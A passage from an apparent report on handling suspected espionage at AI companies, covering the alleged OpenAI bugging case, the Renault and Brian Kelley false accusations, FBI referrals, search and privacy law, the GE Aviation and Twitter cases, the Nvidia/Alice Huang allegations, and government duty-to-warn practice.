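By late November the prosecution's case for a Saudi connection looked weaker. In a motion for Alfozan's release, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 24 November Judge Tse agreed to release him, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

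Alfozan had to put up half of his $1 million bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

Prosecutors have since asked a judge to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported on 3 December that his lawyer says he has complied with every condition of his release. His trial will begin on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge who threw out Ding's espionage convictions. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Chhabria was worried that the defence wasn't getting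 all the evidence it should.

| Question | Evidence | Who could obtain it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the recorder? | The device itself | OpenAI | Behind a television in an executive conference room |
| When did it get there? | OpenAI's examination, by a method it hasn't disclosed | OpenAI | About 28 September |
| Who put it there? | Office footage, the hidden camera, the bag | OpenAI | Alfozan, prosecutors allege; he has pleaded not guilty |
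| What did it record? | The encrypted contents | Whoever has the key | Not public |
| For whom? | Private messages, ticket purchases | FBI | No charge of acting for a foreign state |
| Why? | Private messages, testimony from Alfozan or others | FBI, in part | Unknown |

OpenAI gathered most of the evidence about who, when and where in less than a week. Investigators with warrants have spent nearly two months on the last two questions without producing an answer that satisfied Judge Tse. A company in OpenAI's position should therefore describe the act, but not the motive, to its staff and the public.

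### Wrong accusations

In August 2010 an anonymous letter accused a senior manager at Renault, the French carmaker, of taking bribes. Renault's security department investigated for months without telling the police and paid about €300,000 for information from a source whose name it never learned. The source claimed that three managers, some of whom worked on electric cars, had secret bank accounts in Switzerland and Liechtenstein. In January 2011 Renault dismissed all three, and its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, said on national television that the company was certain of the allegations. French newspapers suggested that China was behind the alleged spying, which China denied.

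French investigators checked with the foreign authorities and found that the accounts didn't exist. Renault apologised to the three men in March and later agreed to compensate them. Police arrested a member of Renault's security staff on suspicion of fraud, and the company's second-in-command gave up his post.

Renault's main evidence was the supposed bank records, which Renault had no lawful way to check. The French authorities could check them, and settled the matter within about two months of Renault's complaint. If Renault had gone to them in the autumn, it could have learned that the accusation was false before dismissing anyone.

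Agencies make such mistakes too, even with far greater powers. In the late 1990s the FBI was looking for a Russian spy inside American intelligence and settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. Agents searched his home, found a map of his jogging route in a local park with times marked on it, and took it for a plan of secret meetings. They then sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was in danger and should flee. Kelley reported the visit to the CIA, and the investigators decided that he was an exceptionally disciplined spy. The CIA suspended him for about 18 months, until material from a Russian source identified the real spy, the FBI agent Robert Hanssen.

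Kelley's investigators had reached a point where nothing he did could change their minds. A security team can guard against this by writing down, at the start, what evidence would clear the suspect. If that evidence appears and the team explains it away, someone outside the team should review the case.

Other safeguards are fairly cheap:

- Give one person the whole file and the job of arguing that the suspect is innocent.
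- Check how many colleagues in the same role did the same thing, with their names removed. If a third of the team also copied files that weekend, the alert means little.
- Never rely on a paid source whose claims nobody else can check.
- Write "copied 66 files to a personal account" in the case notes, and keep "stole files for China" out of them.
- Suspend people on full pay, and tell colleagues only that they are away.
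- Let the suspect answer the specific allegation, with a lawyer present if they want one, before anyone decides.
- Have the final decision-maker read a version of the file that omits the suspect's name, nationality and ethnicity.

The last of these has a limit, because travel to a particular country may be part of the evidence. In that case, the file can say "a foreign country" until the decision-maker has judged whether the rest of the evidence is convincing without it.

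## Bringing in the FBI and other agencies

Renault went to the authorities only after it had dismissed three innocent men. An American company with similar suspicions should usually call its local FBI field office first. Other agencies help with particular problems, but most would refer a case of suspected spying at an AI company to the FBI.

| Agency | When a company should call it | What it does | Main limit |
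|---|---|---|---|
| FBI field office | A foreign state may be spying, stealing secrets or threatening staff | Investigates, warns and arrests | It may decline the case |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) | The company wants general advice | Publishes warnings and guides | It doesn't investigate |
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | The company has a facility clearance, which lets it hold or access classified information under a contract | Takes reports of suspicious contacts and advises on protecting classified work | It offers little to companies without clearances |
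| Military investigators, such as the Naval Criminal Investigative Service | The case involves a military contract, base or service member | Investigate, in coordination with the FBI | They can't take over a purely civilian case |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | State hackers may be attacking the company, especially if it does defence work | Shares technical information about attacks | It doesn't investigate a company's employees |

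Each FBI field office has a private-sector coordinator, whose job is to know local companies. A security chief should meet the coordinator before there is a case, and get the night-time phone number of a supervisor on a counterintelligence squad. The FBI also supports two industry groups, InfraGard and the Domestic Security Alliance Council, which are useful for general warnings. Nobody should discuss a suspected employee at their meetings, because competitors attend.

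These contacts have become less dependable because of deep cuts to the FBI's counterintelligence squads. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, attributed the cuts to President Trump's and FBI Director Kash Patel's focus on violent crime and immigration. A company should check every few months that its contact still works on counterintelligence. It should also know a prosecutor at the local US attorney's office in case the squad is too busy to call back.

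Other agencies have been reorganising too. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced that the office that includes NCSC would shrink by more than 40%. In September 2026 NCSC still offered its guides on insider threats, and its latest warning for industry was from April. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA planned to regroup around five mission centres from October, including ones for AI, China and cyber. An AI company that already works with the NSA should ask who is now responsible for that relationship.

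Companies with facility clearances have less choice about whom to tell. Federal rules require them to report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), and to report possible espionage to the FBI and send DCSA a copy. An AI company with one classified contract should decide in advance which of its staff these rules cover, because a recruiter may approach someone who works on both classified and commercial projects.

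### Preparing a referral

Steptoe recommends that companies write guidelines for when to involve law enforcement. A short list is enough:

- a foreign government, or someone who may represent one, is paying, directing or threatening an employee
- someone has copied model weights or other secrets that the company can't replace
- a suspected thief is about to leave the country
- staff have found a hidden recording device

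Leaks to journalists and arguments about working conditions don't belong on it. If an employee has a ticket for the next morning, the company should call with whatever it has. Otherwise it can spend a day or two preparing a file, which should contain:

- a one-page chronology that separates what the records show from what investigators suspect
- the employee's full name, immigration status if known, travel plans and remaining access
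- the original logs, or exact copies, and the name of someone who can explain them in court
- a description of the stolen information, how the company protected it and what it is worth
- a list of everyone who knows about the case and everything the company has already done

Estimates of the value of stolen technology can affect the sentence years later. In *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit heard the appeal of a Chinese intelligence officer who had targeted GE Aviation, and reviewed several ways to calculate the loss he had intended. GE put the cost of developing one engine at $107 million. The trial judge instead assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1% of GE's business for one year, which came to about $50 million. An AI company could face the same dispute over whether stolen code is worth what it cost to write or what a rival could earn with it.

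The steps the FBI can take next depend on how much evidence it has. The table shows how the Attorney General's guidelines apply to the hypothetical engineer who took money from a foreign consultant.

| Type of inquiry | What the FBI needs | What the company might bring | What the FBI can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose, but no particular evidence | A suspicious consultancy has written to six engineers | Check government files, interview people and watch them in public |
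| Preliminary investigation | Information or an allegation that someone may be committing a crime or threatening national security | One engineer took the consultancy's money and hid it from his employer | Also demand phone and bank records with national security letters; it normally has six months, which supervisors can extend |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate this | He also copied unreleased code before each trip to meet the consultant | Also ask a court for wiretaps and search warrants |

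The company can therefore help most by providing the facts that move a case from one row to the next. If the FBI already has the consultant's name in its files, even a thin report could be enough. The FBI may also find nothing and close the case without telling the company why.

### What the company gives up

After a referral, the FBI and federal prosecutors decide when to search or arrest. An economic espionage charge also needs approval from a senior Justice Department official in Washington. The company can explain how much damage a delay might cause, but it can't block or require an arrest.

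The FBI may ask the company to keep the suspect at work. It generally can't compel a private employer to do this, and the company can still dismiss someone who broke its rules. But dismissal could end the investigation, so the company may end up still employing someone it believes is stealing from it. Before agreeing, the company should settle with the FBI what the suspect can still access, when the arrangement ends, and whom to call if the suspect starts copying files outside working hours. The government won't compensate the company for anything the suspect steals in the meantime. A company shouldn't let any suspect it keeps at work for the FBI have access to model weights.

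A prosecution also makes secrets harder to keep. Judges can protect trade secrets in court, but employees may have to testify and the defence can demand company records. Lawyers should give the FBI facts and original documents, but not their own interview notes. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states held that someone who voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government can't later claim privilege to withhold them from others.

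A company listed on an American stock exchange may have to announce the theft. It normally has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that the incident is material to investors. The Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, so the company should ask the FBI about a delay in their first conversation.

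The company may also discover that it broke the law itself, for instance if an engineer took controlled technology abroad on a company laptop. The Justice Department and the Commerce Department, which enforces most of the relevant export rules, treat companies more leniently if they report their own violations promptly. But telling an FBI agent doesn't count as a disclosure to the Commerce Department. A lawyer should check for such violations before the first meeting with the FBI, but an urgent call shouldn't wait for that check.

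### Customer data

A company can usually give the FBI its own business records, including an employee's badge swipes and work files, without a court order. Its lawyers may still ask for a subpoena, because having one makes it easier to answer an employee or a European regulator who objects.

The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer communications services to the public from voluntarily giving the contents of customers' messages to anyone, or account records to the government. A company can disclose this data if the user consents, if it needs to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency in which someone could die or be seriously injured. How the act applies to chatbot conversations is less settled, so a cautious AI company would treat them like messages.

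The property exception could matter if a spy used the company's own chatbot to plan a theft. A narrow search for a stolen file name would be easier to defend than reading all of the suspect's family's conversations with the chatbot. Unless the case is urgent, the company can preserve the data and wait for a warrant.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical information about attacks with the government and each other. It protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Information they share with the government is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

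The law covers information such as the web address of a server that hackers use, or a trick that gets employees to open a malicious file, but not a suspicion that an engineer has taken money from a foreign consultant. So one AI company could warn another about a fake recruiter's malware under this law, but it would need a different legal basis to share the names of the employees the recruiter had befriended.

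The law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress has alternated between short renewals and lapses since the original ten-year term ended in 2025. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest short extension in September. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years but the Senate version wouldn't, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Trump's senior cyber officials want a straightforward extension, and on 1 November 35 business groups asked for the ten-year renewal.

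The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He accuses the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a government agency with the same initials as the law, of having threatened free speech.

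If the law lapses, companies can still report crimes to the FBI, and information they shared earlier stays protected. The lapse would have more effect on routine exchanges between companies, because lawyers might want to approve each one. An AI company should have a contract ready that lets it keep exchanging urgent warnings with its main competitors.

### The private search rule

Under *Burdeau v. McDowell*, the Fourth Amendment does not cover private searches. Later Supreme Court cases set limits on what investigators can do with the results of such a search.

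In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered boxes of film to the wrong company. Employees opened them, read labels suggesting the films were obscene, and called the FBI. Agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the agents had searched further than the employees, who hadn't watched the films.

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder in a tube. They put the bags back and called the government. An agent took them out again and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The court allowed this because the agent learned little by reopening the parcel that the employees couldn't have told him, and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

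Suppose a security guard finds a suspect's personal USB drive and an analyst opens 20 of its 500 files. The FBI can probably look at the same 20 without a warrant, but it should get one for the other 480. The analyst therefore needs to record exactly which files she opened.

The rule is harder to apply when software does the searching. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's systems had matched a customer's email attachments to known images of child abuse, and Google reported them without anyone looking at them. A government agent then opened them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that he needed one, because Google's employees hadn't seen the images in that customer's email. Some other appeals courts have disagreed, but in California, an AI system's scan of a suspect's private files may not be enough to let the FBI read them without a warrant.

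### When a company becomes the government's agent

If the FBI has a company conduct a search, the Fourth Amendment applies as if agents had conducted it. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a murder suspect's wife hadn't acted for the police when she offered them his guns, because the idea was hers. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), it held that private railways' drug tests counted as government searches, even though federal rules hadn't required all of them, because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted to share the results.

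Courts in the western states decide whether a private searcher acted as a government agent by asking whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help law enforcement or had other reasons. In a 1981 case, an airline employee opened a suitcase hoping for a reward from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had paid him for information before. The appeals court treated him as the government's agent even though nobody had asked him to open that suitcase. A corporate investigator who used to work for the FBI could run a similar risk by doing favours for former colleagues.

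| What happens | Likely result in court |
|---|---|
| The company reviews its own logs before calling the FBI | A private search |
| It continues its usual monitoring afterwards | Probably still private, if it would have done the same without the FBI |
| An agent asks a guard to look in the suspect's bag | A government search, which normally needs a warrant |
| A guard decides to open the bag while an agent watches | Uncertain |
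| The company lets the FBI copy a company laptop | Usually lawful, because the company can consent |
| The FBI supplies the questions for an interview the suspect must attend to keep his job | A court may treat the answers as compelled by the government |

The rule is less of a problem for work equipment, as the fifth row shows. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), employees copied the hard drive of a colleague's office computer after an FBI agent contacted their company. The appeals court assumed that they had acted for the government but allowed the evidence, because the employer could consent to a search of its own computer. The rule matters most for bags, private phones and personal accounts.

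The last row reflects a 2019 New York decision about Deutsche Bank. The bank's lawyers had interviewed a trader, Gavin Black, who would have lost his job if he had refused. The judge found that the government had effectively outsourced its investigation to the bank and had compelled Black's statements. The judge let Black's conviction stand because prosecutors hadn't used the statements against him.

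If a court finds that the government searched illegally, it can exclude the evidence and anything investigators found because of it. The company could still use the material to dismiss the employee. To protect a prosecution, the company's investigators should record who suggested each step and the business reason for it. If an agent suggests searching something private, the investigator can ask the agent to get a warrant.

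### MI5 and the police in Britain

Companies in Britain can get advice from the National Protective Security Authority, a part of MI5 set up in 2023. It publishes guidance on vetting, insider risk and approaches over professional networking sites. It advises the most important organisations directly, while a small AI company will mostly rely on the public guidance. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, handles hacking. It shares the abbreviation NCSC with the American counterintelligence centre, so a company with offices in both countries should write the names out in its emergency plan.

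In October 2024 Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand launched joint guidance for technology companies. NCSC recommends that a company's incident plan name the people responsible for critical decisions and set out when a problem must go to someone more senior.

MI5 investigates spies but can't arrest them, so it works with counter-terrorism police. Under the National Security Act 2023, someone who takes a trade secret for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years. Prosecutors can succeed by showing that the person ought reasonably to have known about the link to the foreign power. This might help prosecutors convict an engineer who claims he never asked who was behind a consultancy.

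British judges don't automatically exclude evidence from an improper search, but they can if using it would make the trial unfair. A company still shouldn't let the police direct its staff informally. If the police ask an employee to befriend a suspect and secretly report back, the employee becomes a "covert human intelligence source", and the police need formal authorisation first.

### GE Aviation and the arrest of Yanjun Xu

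In March 2017, David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio, received the invitation through LinkedIn to speak in Nanjing. He told his hosts that he couldn't share GE's confidential information, but he didn't tell GE about the talk. Before leaving, he copied five of the company's export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission. In China he met Xu, who was using a false name.

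The FBI began investigating the trip after Zheng returned. Nothing in the Sixth Circuit's account suggests that GE had noticed it first, and the FBI won't reveal how it learned about Xu. Bradley Hull, one of the agents on the case, said in an interview for *Tricked and Extradited* (Ingber, 2026) that agents questioned Zheng for nearly eight hours in November 2017 before he admitted that some of what he had done was illegal. Zheng agreed to help them, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him.

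The FBI then controlled nearly everything Zheng told Xu. Hull's team wrote a long script in English and Mandarin with different replies for different situations, because Zheng often had to message Xu late at night when no agent was with him. The agents had used a search warrant to get years of Xu's iPhone backups. They learned from his diary that he hated his boss, so they had Zheng complain about a difficult boss of his own.

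The agents needed Zheng to deal with Xu directly, but the university had made the first contact. So Zheng offered to give another talk during the Chinese New Year holiday, when Hull knew the campus would be empty. The university official referred him to Xu, as the agents had hoped.

GE played a smaller but necessary part. In January 2018, Xu asked for information about system specifications and the design process. With GE's cooperation, Zheng emailed him a two-page company document with a label warning that it was proprietary, according to the Justice Department. The label made it harder for Xu to claim later that he thought the information was public. GE had to decide which real information it could disclose without serious harm.

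Xu next asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer and agreed to meet him in Europe. He wanted Zheng to hand over his GE laptop in Amsterdam and collect it in Paris a week later. The FBI preferred Brussels because the Belgians had agreed to help and had a similar law against economic espionage, which would make extradition easier. Zheng told Xu that he couldn't get to Amsterdam because his boss was taking the GE team to an Easter brunch in Brussels. Hull told Ingber that Xu swore at Zheng, because Xu had his government's permission to visit the Netherlands and France but not Belgium. FBI staff from the American embassy went to a brunch in Brussels and pretended to be the GE team, in case anyone was watching.

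Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague on 1 April 2018, after briefly losing them in a crowd of tourists. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and several blank memory cards. The two men had four phones between them, and someone remotely wiped one shortly after the arrest.

Belgium extradited Xu that October. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024), a jury convicted him in 2021, and the appeals court upheld his 20-year sentence in July 2024 and again in an amended opinion that August. In November 2024 the United States freed Xu in exchange for three Americans held in China. He had spent about six and a half years in custody.

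The operation was still very valuable to the FBI. Xu's accounts contained more than five terabytes of data, including records of meetings with sources and payments to them. The case also helped expose a Chinese student Xu had recruited, who had joined the US Army. GE benefited less. It learned what China wanted to know about its engines, but its employees had to testify, and the courts could not recover the files Zheng had already copied.

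### Twitter and the flight of Ali Alzabarah

The FBI's *Criminal Complaint* (2019) describes much of what happened at Twitter. Alzabarah's job was to keep the site running, which gave him no reason to look up individual users. In six months he opened the private data of more than 6,000 of them, including about 5,500 on one day in June 2015. He continued while on leave in Saudi Arabia, where he connected his work laptop to the network of a company that worked for the royal family.

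| Date | What happened | What Twitter knew | What the FBI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May to 18 November 2015 | Alzabarah opened users' private data | Its systems held evidence of the access, but it didn't stop him | Unclear |
| Late 2015 | Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about him, The New York Times reported in 2018 | That Saudi Arabia was cultivating him | Unclear, though it may have been the source |
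| 2 December, afternoon | Twitter questioned him, took his laptop and put him on leave | That he admitted looking at the data but blamed curiosity | Not clear whether it knew in advance |
| 2 December, 7:18pm | An associate picked him up and called a Saudi official | Probably nothing | Agents were watching him; it obtained phone records afterwards |
| 3 December, 7am | He flew to Los Angeles with his wife and daughter | He resigned by email during the journey | Unclear |
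| 3 December, about 3pm | He left Los Angeles for Saudi Arabia | Too late to matter | Unclear |
| November 2019 | Prosecutors announced charges | | That he had allegedly acted as a Saudi agent |

The agents watching him that evening must either have been interested in him already or have learned about him that day. The court records don't show whether the FBI had asked Twitter to wait. The common story that a careless company warned a spy before the FBI knew about him is therefore too simple.

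Alzabarah stayed in the United States for more than 22 hours after leaving Twitter's office, so lack of time may not have been the only reason the FBI didn't arrest him. The bureau may also have lacked probable cause. The appeals court for the western states had ruled in 2012 that employees don't break the main computer-crime law just by misusing data they are allowed to access, and Alzabarah may still have had permission to use the tool. Much of the evidence that he was helping Saudi Arabia came from his phone records and private notes, which Twitter couldn't obtain.

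Twitter also had good reason to act quickly, because Saudi critics could go to prison if the government identified them. But it could have protected them without confronting him, by taking the tool away from every engineer who didn't need it. It restricted access to user data after he had left.

Twitter told its users and staff little. In February 2016 it informed Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, that a "bug" had let another account see his email address and phone number. Abdulaziz later sued the company. In BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*, a former executive said Twitter's top lawyer had told him never to talk about the case. The FBI may need a company to keep quiet for a time, but a company that has lost data about people in danger should ask how soon it can warn them, and tell them enough to protect themselves.

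GE and Twitter faced different problems, so GE's success doesn't prove that waiting is better. At GE, Zheng was willing to cooperate, and a five-month delay risked little beyond a two-page document. Alzabarah, at Twitter, had an official he could call and a country he could go to, and every extra day could have exposed more dissidents. The publicly known cases are also a biased sample, because neither the FBI nor a company is likely to publicise a case in which they waited and lost something important.

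The two cases support agreeing with the FBI in advance on when to confront a suspect. If Twitter had done so, it could have quietly removed Alzabarah's access that morning while prosecutors decided whether they had enough for a warrant. They might have decided that they didn't, and he might have left anyway. Before it interviews a suspect, a company should therefore ask the FBI what agents would do if the person went straight to the airport, and how many more days they would need before they could do more.

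## What the government knows and the company is not told

A company can ask the FBI about people it suspects, but American intelligence agencies may have spent a year monitoring someone it trusts and has no reason to ask about. If unnamed officials quoted in the press are right, this happened at Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI models.

### Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive

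In June 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, toasted the AI boom with some of his main Asian customers at a bar in Taipei. He was next to Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia's technology. The two aren't related. The New York Times described the scene in *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* in October 2025, so anyone at Nvidia could have read about their acquaintance a year before the scandal.

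American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 because they suspected restricted chips were reaching China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Nvidia therefore knew by mid-2025 that this customer might be breaking export law, which is a different allegation from spying. Singapore opened its own case in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers, and its government says the case is unrelated to espionage.

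*Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, in late summer 2025. Teter asked whether the department's export-control bureau was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Bloomberg also reported that the bureau's staff then had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler.

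Intelligence officials told The New York Times that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, and that American agencies had monitored her communications for at least a year. Agencies normally hide Americans' names in reports based on intercepted messages. Officials asked for the name of one American in her messages, and it was Jensen Huang, according to Mesa (2026) in *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized*. Revell (2026) reported in *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that the two allegedly met several times while she was under American surveillance.

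The table shows who reportedly knew about this before the public did. It relies mainly on unnamed sources who spoke to Axios and The New York Times, as summarised by Mesa, by Cameron (2026), in *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?*, and in Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026).

| Person | What the person reportedly knew | Response |
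|---|---|---|
| President Donald Trump | Officials briefed him in late 2025 and again around his visit to China in May 2026, and he declined to get involved | He said he heard "not too long ago", and not during the trip, but also that someone "could have" mentioned it |
| Secretary of State Marco Rubio | He oversaw a classified memo about Alice Huang before the trip, and pressed Trump about her | He declined to comment |
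| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | He received the memo | A Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't testify on 17 December |
| Jensen Huang | Nobody has reported that officials told him | He testified that they never warned him |
| Nvidia's other directors | Unclear | They opened an investigation after the press reports |

Jensen Huang joined Trump's trip at the last minute, although some officials had reservations. The same month, the short-selling firm Culper Research publicly questioned his closeness to Alice Huang. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, but its warning was available to Nvidia's directors, unlike the memo.

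The spying allegation became public in late October 2026. Jensen Huang at first called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed normal (Yang, 2026, *Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties normal amid Washington's spy probe*). On 8 November, in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, he told staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The board announced an investigation the same day, and two days later Nvidia said its independent directors had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, to conduct it.

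In its first statement, Nvidia said the board had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the board seemed to have reached its conclusion before investigating (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He had a point, because a board could use those words whether or not it had looked for evidence.

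Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia appointed its finance chief to run the company temporarily. Trump then publicly urged the board to rehire Huang. He was chief executive again by 3 December, according to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026), and he told senators that day that he had no evidence Alice Huang was a spy. He also said he had never reported the affair, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton's *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (2026).

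China's government called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (2026). Prosecutors haven't charged Alice Huang. Separately from the export case, the Justice Department is investigating whether she broke foreign agent laws, according to CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say*.

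Even if the allegation is true, China may not have been after Nvidia's designs. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told Mesa that an intelligence service that targets top executives is interested in politics, because powerful people listen to those executives' recommendations. He doesn't believe Jensen Huang knowingly worked for China. Nvidia has lobbied for looser limits on selling chips there, but it had an obvious commercial reason to do so, and no public evidence shows that the relationship changed its position. If Mattis is right, the main danger is political influence, which the board's assurance about secrets doesn't address and logs of file transfers wouldn't reveal.

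The lack of a warning may still have mattered in practice. On 3 December, a senator asked Jensen Huang about the phone and laptop that Alice Huang had been able to use. He replied that he now had new ones and had returned the old ones to Nvidia. If officials had warned the company in late 2025, it could have checked both devices for spyware then.

### Why officials may keep quiet

A warning can reveal how an agency learned something. If Jensen Huang had confronted Alice Huang after an FBI warning in 2025, she might have guessed that someone was reading her messages. If she had been working for the ministry, it could then have changed how it communicated with her and others. An agency can protect its source by naming someone without giving evidence, but people may not believe an unexplained warning about someone they love.

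Warnings can also damage a criminal case. The Justice Department had taken over the Megaspeed investigation and reportedly asked the Commerce Department to pause its own. Prosecutors investigating a customer can't be sure at first who at the supplier is a witness and who might be a suspect. The FBI faced a similar problem in 2016, when it considered warning Trump's campaign that Russia might be cultivating its staff. Bill Priestap, then the FBI's head of counterintelligence, decided against it. He later told the Justice Department's inspector general that a warning might have led anyone on the campaign who was working with Russia to change tactics or cover it up.

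The intelligence may also be too weak to act on. Mattis said it takes time to turn a tip into something more definite. This explains a delay of a few months better than a delay of a year. Prosecutors need enough evidence to convict, but an agency needs much less for a defensive briefing, in which it warns a person or company that a foreign service is targeting them.

Officials can choose not to act. Rubio reportedly pressed Trump about Alice Huang, and Trump said he didn't want to get involved. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has linked Trump's attitude to the $25 million that Nvidia promised for a White House ballroom. But the reporting doesn't establish whether officials briefed Trump before Nvidia made the contribution, or whether the contribution affected any decision.

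Sometimes nobody at a company is cleared to hear the information, but that is a poor excuse in this case. While Jensen Huang was out of his job, Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials speak to the board and give it assurances about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Officials who could talk to the directors about bringing him back could probably have found a way to warn them too.

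### What a warning can achieve

Around 2015, the FBI gave Eric Swalwell, then a California congressman, a defensive briefing about Christine Fang, a suspected Chinese spy who had helped raise money for his campaign. He cut off contact with her, and officials didn't accuse him of wrongdoing. Fang left the country in mid-2015, and prosecutors never publicly charged her with spying. The briefing protected Swalwell, but the FBI lost its chance to learn more by watching her in the United States.

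British officials sometimes give such warnings openly. In January 2022 MI5 alerted Parliament that Christine Lee, a London solicitor, was secretly working to influence politicians for the Chinese Communist Party. Lee denied it, and prosecutors didn't charge her. She took MI5 to the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services, and it ruled against her in 2024. An American agency could also warn a company before the agency had enough evidence for a trial, but a person wrongly named would have no similar tribunal.

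The government is less likely to warn individual targets when there are many of them. In 2017 the Associated Press interviewed nearly 80 Americans whose email accounts Russian government hackers had tried to break into. Only two had heard about it from the FBI, which had known of the campaign for at least a year. AI companies employ thousands of people whom a foreign service might approach, so an overworked FBI squad is likely to brief only a few of them.

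### A duty that covers violence but not theft

American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn under *Intelligence Community Directive 191*, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them, whether or not the victim is American.

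The directive does not cover stealing a model or befriending a chief executive. If an agency learned that a foreign service planned to kidnap an AI researcher in Dubai, it would normally have to warn her, but it could decide to say nothing if the service planned to pay her for code.

Even when an agency has a duty to warn someone of violence, it can withhold a warning that would unduly endanger its staff, sources or methods, though it must record why. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, a press-freedom group sued to find out whether American agencies had known of a threat to him. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the agencies refuse to confirm or deny having such records. A victim's family may therefore never learn whether an agency met this duty, and a company would probably have the same difficulty if the duty covered theft.

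### Clearances and one-time briefings

A security clearance, which AI companies often regard as the solution, only makes an employee eligible to receive secrets legally. The employee also needs a reason to see each piece of information, known as a "need to know", and an agency decides whether they have one. The Supreme Court noted in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

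| Route | Who has to start it | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal clearance | An agency, or a company that already has a facility clearance | A person can see classified information that a particular job requires | Access ends with the job |
| Facility clearance | A government customer or a cleared contractor | A company can work on a classified contract | It covers that work, not general threats to the company |
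| Homeland Security programme for critical infrastructure | A federal official who nominates someone | Selected people at important private companies can receive classified warnings without a contract | Agencies choose what to share |
| One-time briefing | The agency that has the information | A person without a clearance can hear specific secrets after signing a promise to keep them | The person can't repeat them to colleagues |
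| Unclassified warning | Any agency willing to write one | The whole security team can use it | It usually leaves out the evidence |

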